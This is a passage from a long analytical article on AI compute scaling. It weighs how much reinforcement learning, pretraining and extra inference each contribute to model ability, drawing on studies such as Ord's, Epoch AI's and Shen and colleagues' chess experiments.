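Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs and that, for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. But it says RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of inference, and a slope on one mathematics exam can't measure that. It also argues that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly.

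The reply gives three reasons to doubt the 10,000 figure: OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, there were few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders don't have. The missing numbers matter less than they seem to, because calculating a slope requires only relative amounts of compute. Ord's November paper reproduces another version of the o1 charts on which OpenAI printed those relative amounts, and they confirm the hundredfold range. The lack of RL curves for anything other than AIME is a more serious gap.

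Epoch AI's better objection is that the slope depends on how a developer does RL. It cites a study in which a newer method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less compute than OpenAI used for o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total. Epoch AI thinks methods have probably improved considerably since then, mostly through better and more varied tasks. If the slope at the frontier has doubled, ten times more RL now improves performance as much as ten times more inference, and Ord's millionfold increase in RL compute falls to a thousandfold. Epoch AI had no newer curve from a leading developer to confirm this, so the o1 and o3 slopes are best treated as measurements of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025.

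Ord had softened his position before this reply. The October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?* predicted one more jump in reasoning from another tenfold increase in RL, and concluded that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". He told a commenter that this line came across as stronger than he had intended. The November version changed the wording to "may be losing" and allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he said that pretraining, RL and inference each have their own dynamics and that nobody knows whether good new ways to scale will turn up.

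Ord's claim concerns only compute's contribution to progress, which is one factor in how fast AI improves. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

### Agent swarms as another form of inference scaling

By autumn 2026, agent swarms had emerged as a possible source of further gains. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes how OpenAI has begun to train models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

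Ord treats such swarms as inference scaling with a penalty for coordination. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises Ord's essay in *Import AI 475* (2026). In one comparison, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. The loss compounds, so at the same rate, using 100 times as many agents would help only as much as giving one agent 9 to 25 times as many tokens.

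Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more pessimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he agrees that swarms save time but finds that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He also says he would like more experimental data. Both estimates describe agents with much less training in teamwork than developers may attempt next. RL made long reasoning worth paying for in 2024, and it could make large swarms worth paying for too, though Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train".

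## The view that reinforcement learning and pretraining need each other

The arguments so far compare the gains from using a chip for pretraining with the gains from using it for RL. A third view is that these gains can't be assessed separately, because the gains from RL depend on the base model. If that is right, a developer that stops improving its base models will eventually gain less from RL as well.

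### Why RL needs occasional successes

Because RL learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, the model has to succeed sometimes before RL can help it. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, then for a group of n rollouts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a developer samples rollouts for a hard problem in groups of 64. If a weaker model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about 0.6% of groups contain a success, so the chips generate more than 150 useless groups for every useful one. If a stronger model succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 47% of groups are useful.

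A stronger base model can therefore cut the compute needed for RL on such a problem by a factor of 100, provided it takes no more compute to run. This is the case if the developer pretrained a model of the same size on more text. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a larger model uses more compute per token, so a fixed RL budget allows fewer rollouts and updates. If the stronger model had ten times the parameters, it would still use only a tenth of the compute per success. On an easier problem, which the larger model solves 40% of the time and the smaller one 20%, the smaller model would take less compute to train. Better base models save the most RL compute on problems that weaker models rarely solve.

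The difference is larger on tasks with many steps. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified learner that earns a reward only if it makes every decision in a sequence correctly. With 12 decisions, a learner that gets each one right half the time succeeds once in about 4,100 attempts. At 70% per decision, it succeeds once in 72 attempts, and at 90%, more than once in four. The researchers also ran RL on a real model with 1 billion parameters, using school-level maths problems. Its reward stayed near zero at first, while copies that had first trained on worked solutions improved sooner.

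Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, count how many of a group's n rollouts carry a usable signal on average:

useful rollouts = n × [1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The pⁿ term removes the groups in which every rollout succeeds. Chen and colleagues add that a single success may not be enough for a stable update. They estimate that at 0.1% accuracy, a developer may need 10,000 or more rollouts of one problem to get one.

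Chen and colleagues tested a very weak model, with half a billion parameters, on problems in combinatorics and probability. On one set of test problems it started at 2.6%. RL alone raised the score to 3.5%, and training on several worked solutions per problem raised it to 4.3%. Alternating the two methods, and using a problem for RL only once the model solved it at least 5% of the time, raised it to 14.2%. A larger reasoning model had written some of the worked solutions, so the weak model did not achieve that score on its own. The benefit was also narrow, since performance on a test of general reasoning barely changed.

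### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

If RL only reinforces what the base model already does now and then, the base model should, given enough attempts, solve every problem that the RL-trained model can. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on six benchmarks, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. They ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with images.

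The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

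A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could judge six of these AIME problems clearly, and the base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of them. In one solution, it got a negative number for the residents who owned all four items in the question, noted the error and eventually found the right equation.

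They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
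| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL does not always cause the loss at 256 attempts. By step 450, the model had trained on each problem about 29 times. After step 150, it gained 16 points on those problems and only 3 on new ones, which suggests that it was partly memorising them. Using more training problems might avoid much of the loss. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods, three slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems. It is better supported that RL nearly tripled the first-attempt score on new problems but added almost nothing at 256 attempts.

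According to Chen and colleagues, Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) claims instead that RL can itself extend what a model can solve if training goes on long enough. Yue and colleagues name larger-scale RL and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit. Their longest run in the table used about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of the number used to train R1-Zero. In their own run, however, more training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. If long training does widen that range, the choice of problems and the method must matter as well as the number of steps.

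Later work mostly supports Yue and colleagues for ordinary benchmarks. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which questions models could answer before and after RL. Within the number of attempts they allowed, some questions became solvable, but more became unsolvable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, and its average chance of solving one on the first try was 23.5%. These problems were easy, so the result is weak evidence about hard ones. The same paper found that short RL runs mainly taught the model to format its answers properly, and that longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no examples of the expected format, so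 some of the first-attempt gain in their table may also come from better formatting.

RL can be very valuable even if it only draws out abilities the base model already has. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. In the comparison of RL methods, first-attempt scores on new problems remained more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. RL could more than double those scores without adding any new abilities. But on this account the base model sets the limit, and once RL has closed the gap, further progress has to come from somewhere else. One alternative Yue and colleagues found is distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. Their distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation works for a developer who is catching up, but the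 developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to distill from.

### What pretraining has to supply

The results conflict partly because nobody knows exactly what data large models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then ran RL on problems of different lengths and tested the models with up to 128 attempts, counting a solution as correct only if every step was right.

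On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved the model's first attempt but never its result at 128 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, extended the range of problems it could solve. The trained model also became better at problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. RL on problems of 17 to 20 operations was much less effective, because the base model almost never earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails at first but solves in some of many attempts, and choosing again as the model improves. On this evidence, RL can move the limit that Yue and colleagues measured, at least when a developer has a steady supply of slightly harder problems.

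A second experiment varied the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues wrote some problems in a new setting, keeping the arithmetic but changing the story. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skills to the new setting. At 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

This supports the claim that RL needs pretraining, but it doesn't show that RL needs ever larger pretraining runs. A developer might supply the missing 1% by choosing the pretraining text better. Zhang and colleagues also tested a short extra stage between pretraining and RL, in which the model predicts the next token on data close to the RL tasks. With the same total compute, this stage followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. However, a larger model or a longer run may still be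 the only practical way to cover skills that developers can't list in advance.

### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues measured how the amount of pretraining affects the improvement from RL. They used chess because a program can check every move and small models can play reasonably well. They pretrained models at ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, a chain of thought made of chess moves instead of words. After that, they ran RL on puzzles using the GRPO algorithm, with eight rollouts per puzzle, and rewarded a rollout only if every move was right.

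The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Shen and colleagues took each model at several points in its pretraining, applied the same fine-tuning and ran 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of medium-to-hard puzzles that the model solves on the first attempt after RL, and C_RL is the compute used for RL. C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the second part of the formula is zero when C_RL equals C_ref. N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens.

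L is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts moves in human games it has not seen. The function f turns this loss into the expected score at the reference amount of RL. With the fitted values, a loss of 0.55 gives a score of about 14% and a loss of 0.50 gives about 24%. RL did not let the poorly pretrained models catch up. The loss predicted the order of the models' scores better as RL went on, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰.

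The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the logarithm of T and, more weakly, with the logarithm of N. Ten times more pretraining tokens add about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from every tenfold increase in RL. More pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and also increases the gain from further RL. In the earlier calculation from Ord's exchange rates, a tenfold increase in RL was worth the same whatever the base model. If Shen and colleagues' slope holds more widely, that calculation undervalues pretraining for a developer who plans a lot of RL.

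The formula is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it can describe only the part of an S-shaped RL curve before it flattens. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough for Shen and colleagues to estimate where their scores would level off. Across ten runs with the same model size and the same kind of RL, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles, and the models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. This is the study's most direct evidence against the idea that RL can completely replace larger pretraining runs, because it suggests that even unlimited RL would not make up for too little pretraining.

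### How to divide a fixed budget

With a given amount of compute, a developer can pretrain for longer or switch to RL sooner. In the measured runs, it was best at small budgets to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, because starting RL early on a weak model wasted compute. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

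Shen and colleagues then used their law to predict the results of training recipes they had not run. They combined it with a Chinchilla-style formula that predicts pretraining loss from model size and the amount of training text, and compared about 400 ways of splitting each compute budget. At the budget where each model size first became the best choice, the best RL share rose from about 20% of compute for 50 million parameters to about 28% for 680 million. The amount of pretraining text stayed close to what the Chinchilla approach would recommend for the same pretraining compute.

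Pretraining runs can still grow as RL's share of compute rises. If the total budget grew a hundredfold while RL's share went from 20% to 28%, RL compute would grow 140-fold and pretraining compute 90-fold. These shares are close to the quarter implied by Ord's exchange rates and the third that Pope suggested. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the 20% and 28% come from chess puzzles, Ord's rates from two OpenAI charts and Pope's figure from a rule of thumb. The exact share matters little because the predicted score barely changes around the best split, although the range of good splits moves towards RL as budgets grow.

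The best split also depends on what the developer wants to improve. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL helped the smallest model early in training but did almost nothing for the larger ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. Extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. A developer therefore has more reason to spend compute on pretraining if its customers can easily check many attempts, for instance by running software tests, than if they see only one answer.

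To find out why the two measures differ, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 chains of thought per puzzle and compared the probability of each move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. These opposite effects partly cancel out when the model gets 16 attempts.

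Shen and colleagues describe the moves that RL promoted as nearly absent beforehand, but a move with a probability of 4% would still appear at least once in 93% of groups of 64 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as an existing ability. If a puzzle needed three such moves in a row, and the moves were independent, the model would solve it about once in 16,000 attempts. RL might strengthen each kind of move on separate, easier puzzles until the model could produce the whole sequence. That would make a practically unsolvable puzzle solvable, as happened with the longer arithmetic problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. However, the chess models still struggled with lines of more than five moves after RL, even though it had taught them to consider more alternatives.

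### From chess puzzles to large language models

The law predicts well within chess. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. The error was smaller when they left out all the runs at one of the three smaller model sizes, but nearly 5 points when they left out all the runs at the largest. The law was least accurate at predicting a larger model from smaller ones, which is what a developer would want it for, even though the largest model has only about three times as many parameters as the next one.

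Frontier models are far beyond that range. The largest pretraining budget in the chess study was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 8 million times less than the estimate for Grok 4. Extra data also helps more in chess than in language. As the number of pretraining tokens grows, the reducible part of the loss falls with an exponent of about 0.68 in chess and about 0.28 in the Chinchilla paper's results for text. Other things being equal, that would make long pretraining look better in chess than it is for a language model. Every chess puzzle also has one correct solution that a program can check, whereas much of the work people want from language models has no single correct solution and can't be checked by a program.

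Shen and colleagues also used one fine-tuning procedure for every model, and an error in how it handled long sequences hurt the smaller models more. Better fine-tuning or a different RL method could change both the slopes and the best split.

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study in ordinary language, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. After the same fine-tuning and RL, the checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and those with more pretraining tokens again improved faster. This makes it less likely that the connection is specific to chess. But they tested only one model size, so they couldn't measure how the best RL share changes as models grow. They say that testing the trend at larger scales is beyond their compute budget.

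The chess results also measure shares of compute in operations, and RL takes more chip time per operation than pretraining does. A developer who pays for chip time should therefore probably give RL a smaller share of operations than those results suggest.

It is uncertain even whether the best share of compute for RL rises or falls as the total budget grows. In Patel and colleagues' model, it first rises and then falls. Their developer can also use extra compute to train on worked solutions, which becomes the better choice at larger budgets. Shen and colleagues held that stage fixed. Patel and colleagues' model is much simpler than a real language model. It assumes that RL can't change what was learned in pretraining, so the amount of pretraining data limits how low the error can go, and halving that minimum error takes about four times as much data. Real RL adjusts the whole network and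 may do better. In both studies, the best split still gives most of the compute to pretraining, and a growing budget doesn't favour freezing the base model and putting all the new compute into RL.

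## How much training compute extra thinking time is worth

Shen et al. and Patel et al. worked out how to divide a training budget but did not count the compute needed to run the finished model. A developer can also let an existing model think for longer instead of changing it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more inference compute the model needs to match one trained with ten times as much compute. Estimates range from about 5 times to 100 times or more, and much of the difference comes from the task and whether anyone can check the answers.

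### Rates from before reasoning models

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that ten times more training compute let programs play the board game Hex equally well with about 15 times less compute during play. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes for different lengths of time, with a search of 64 positions per move. He then let networks trained on the 9 × 9 board search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

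Jones had expected compute during play to be worth much less than the same amount of training compute, so the nearly even rate surprised him. He thinks the two substitute so easily because a search has to improve only the current move, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

At Jones's rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth a 225-fold increase in inference compute (15 × 15). Ord cites Jones for a figure of roughly 1,000. Using 225 instead would reduce Ord's millionfold increase in RL compute to about 50,000-fold.

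Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated the Hex analysis and added results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each contest problem. They fitted curves to the scores and used the curves to estimate how much training compute extra inference compute could save. The last column of the table below converts each result to a common scale.

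| Task | Training compute saved | Extra inference needed | Extra inference per tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, weak play | 10 times | 40 times | 40 times |
| Hex, strong play | 40 times | 13 times | 5 times |
| Programming, 10 programs submitted | 10 times | 28 times | 28 times |
| Programming, unlimited submissions | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |

The last row is the least reliable, because Villalobos and Atkinson extended their curve to twice the range of the data and say they have low confidence in the extrapolation. In the third row, with only ten submissions, extra inference could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute and then stopped helping, a limit that a single exchange rate would leave out.

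For language models in general, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that 10 to 100 times more inference could replace a tenfold increase in training, except on tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills. On tasks with step-by-step reasoning, they thought 100 to 1,000 times more inference could replace a hundredfold increase in training. Ord's 1,000 is the top of that range. They also concluded that extra inference could make GPT-4 perform like a model larger than any that existed, at least on some tasks, which was a good prediction for July 2023.

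### What reasoning models changed

Those estimates come from models that weren't trained to reason at length. Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't fit a curve to chain-of-thought reasoning because they had little data, and because users could turn the technique on or off but couldn't easily adjust how much the model reasoned. RL-trained reasoning models made the length adjustable, and o1's AIME score was still rising after a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

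More recent figures differ widely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models that score 70% on GPQA Diamond. The larger model needed 111,300 tokens to reach that score. The smaller one, trained with a tenth of the compute, needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. However, the paper's text gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times. A smaller model uses less compute per token, so the difference in inference compute is narrower than either ratio.

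Ho and Berg's comparison of Claude models implies a much worse rate. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens and was worth about a threefold increase in training compute. If a second such step had the same effect, matching a tenfold increase would take 100 to 400 times as many tokens. Their figure is better controlled because it compares the same model with and without extended thinking, whereas MIRI's compares different models, which may also have had different data and training methods. But theirs depends on a rough curve for the value of pretraining, and squaring the rate to estimate two steps magnifies small errors in that curve.

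### Why more attempts stop helping

For repeated sampling, the rate depends on how the model's chances vary from problem to problem. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − average over all problems of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Two models with the same first-attempt score can therefore gain very different amounts from more attempts. Each model below solves 10% of problems on the first try. In the middle column, the model's chance of solving each problem follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, so most problems are nearly impossible for it and a few are nearly certain to be solved. The figures are percentages of problems solved at least once.

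| Attempts | Every problem has a 10% chance | Chances vary widely | A tenth are certain, the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 65 | 26 | 10 |
| 100 | nearly 100 | 41 | 10 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100 | 53 | 10 |

Real benchmarks usually look most like the middle column. Each tenfold increase in attempts still helps, but the model soon runs out of problems that it was close to solving. The remaining problems need knowledge or methods that the model rarely or never produces. For those, a better base model or more RL raises the chance that each attempt succeeds.

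The table's figures also depend on someone recognising the right answer. When nobody can check every attempt, the method of choosing among them limits performance. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, its score levelled off as the number of candidates grew, because the filter didn't always keep the best ones. For Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, accuracy levelled off even when they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They suspected the same would happen in programming with enough attempts.

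Within these limits, a small model with many attempts can beat a large one. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) credit that finding to two earlier studies: *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues, and Snell and colleagues' 2024 paper on scaling inference instead of parameters. Both studies used existing models and did not examine how a developer should train a model that it plans to sample many times.

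### Training a model for repeated sampling

Roberts and colleagues took up that question with 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They extended the Chinchilla formula for loss with a term for the number of attempts:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The loss here measures how rarely the model gets a right answer in k attempts. Since one token takes about 2N operations, a fixed inference budget C allows

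k = C / 2N

A larger model reduces the second term of the loss but increases the last term, because the same inference compute allows fewer attempts. The best model is therefore smaller than the Chinchilla formula alone would suggest, and the developer uses the saved training compute to train it on more text.

With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a developer could train either a 455-million-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens, close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter, or a 37-million-parameter model on about 115 billion tokens. Roberts and colleagues gave each model an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, enough for about 2 attempts by the larger model and 27 by the smaller one. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model solved 49.9% and the larger one 27.3%.

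Small models trained for longer outscored Chinchilla-style models on all eight tasks, though both kinds scored close to zero on some. They also stayed ahead after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, sometimes by a smaller margin. On a set of science questions, they scored 66.8% against 57.6% after one kind of fine-tuning. At a fixed inference budget, the formula sometimes predicted that Chinchilla-style models would score lower as their training compute grew, because the bigger models got fewer attempts.

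Both models in the comparison used the same training compute, so the result is a case for smaller models rather than smaller pretraining runs. Developers had already begun training smaller models on more data to make serving cheaper. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, nearly 890 per parameter.

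The results also favor small models because they count a problem as solved if any attempt is right and leave out the compute needed to identify that attempt. They provide little evidence about models that reason through one long answer. Roberts and colleagues extend their recommendations to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 390,000 times the compute of their largest runs.

### When the larger run is cheaper

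Extra thinking time uses more compute for every answer, so whether it is a better choice than more training depends on how much people use the model. If 100 times more training compute is worth 1,000 times more inference compute, as Ord assumes, then 10 times more training compute is worth √1,000, or about 32, times more inference compute.

Let T be the cost of the original training run and S the cost of serving the model over its lifetime with answers of ordinary length. To reach the higher level of ability, the developer can pay either

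longer thinking: T + 32S

or

larger training run: 10T + 3.2S

The factor of 3.2 appears because a larger run normally produces a larger model. Under Chinchilla scaling, the best number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the parameters. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that compute per token is proportional to model size when the text is short. The larger run uses less total compute when 28.8S exceeds 9T, or when S is above about 0.3T.

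That is a low threshold for a popular product. Training the 1-billion-parameter model described earlier took as much compute as generating 60 million answers of 1,000 tokens, so the model would pass the threshold after about 19 million answers, or sooner, since generation usually costs more per operation than training. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of a model the size of GPT-3 with 300 million users who each request 1,000 tokens a day. A year of that use would take about ten times the compute of training, so the service would pass the threshold in less than two weeks.

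The threshold moves a lot with the exchange rate:

| Inference worth a tenfold training increase | Larger run is cheaper once serving costs exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.9 × original training cost |
| 15 times | 0.76 × |
| 32 times | 0.31 × |
| 100 times | 0.09 × |

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that every question needs the higher level of ability. If questions that account for only 1% of serving costs need it, and the original model handles the rest in both cases, the threshold rises a hundredfold, to about 31 times the cost of training. Longer thinking is then the better choice for nearly everyone. This strongly supports using inference scaling on rare, valuable problems, but gives only weak support for using it to improve every chatbot reply.

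Other assumptions also affect the comparison. The larger run's penalty of 3.2 shrinks if the developer trains a smaller model on more text. Very long reasoning costs more per token than short answers, which also favours training. Falling prices favour paying for inference later, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. The comparison makes sense only if longer thinking can reach the higher level of ability.

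### What large budgets bought on unsolved mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a good place to look for that limit, because a computer can check a formal proof and a single solution may justify a large bill. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

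In September, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. The two solutions cost $218 and $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

*FrontierMath Erdős* includes a small, accidental test of extra spending. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its costs using Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In that run, Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but they left this result out of the score. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of conjectures solved from two to three.

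Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software around the model. Over all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI gives for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
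| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

This looks like the middle column of the repeated-sampling table. Astra solved two problems every time and three some of the time. On 56 others it completed 172 attempts, between two and five per problem, and all failed. The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom say that spending more yields more solutions, and it did here, but few for the money.

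Astra might still be able to solve the remaining problems, since a model with a 5% chance per attempt would fail three times in a row 86% of the time. Lean adds to the difficulty, because a model may find a correct argument and then use up its budget while formalising it. For the four models that scored zero, the extra thinking that $300 a problem could buy didn't make up for their being weaker models. Nobody has reported how they would do with a larger budget.

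By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The count mixes different models and budgets, and possibly human work, so it can't show how much extra inference alone would have achieved. Still, within two months, other efforts had solved several problems on which Astra had failed repeatedly.

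First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, offers a cleaner comparison and uses human referees instead of Lean. Its ten problems in October already had unpublished human solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra alone solved 7 of them for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra many times and checks the work, solved 9 for $1,888, about 52 times as much. The two additional solutions may be worth the price to a mathematician who needs them. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors.

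ProofCouncil had solved 7 of the 10 problems in First Proof's previous batch for $3,200. The two batches had different problems, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but by October a single model could get the same score for about a ninetieth of the price.

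## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Ord had to estimate the returns to RL from two OpenAI charts with few data points. Better public measurements come from researchers who ran RL to measure those returns and recorded the compute. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, one of the largest such projects, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They wanted to know whether a developer can predict the result of a long RL run from its early part, as developers already do for pretraining.

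### A curve with a ceiling

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the same problems repeatedly. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems from the same collection that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted a curve to the average pass rate:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

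R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. R follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

A recipe with a low C_mid can perform better in a short run but worse in a long one because its ceiling is lower. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. For the largest run with the 8-billion-parameter model, B was 1.70, so this took about 13 times as much compute. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, B for code was only 1.09, which corresponds to about 56 times as much.

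### What raised the ceiling and what raised the speed

The researchers first changed one design choice at a time, starting from a method close to GRPO and using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. The researchers replaced the loss function from DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, with one called CISPO.

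Other choices mainly affected how fast training approached the ceiling. In a setup called PipelineRL, some chips generate rollouts continuously and receive new parameters as soon as an update finishes, even in the middle of a rollout. This reduced idle time, and training reached about the same ceiling with less compute. How the loss was averaged and how rewards were normalised also had little effect on the ceiling.

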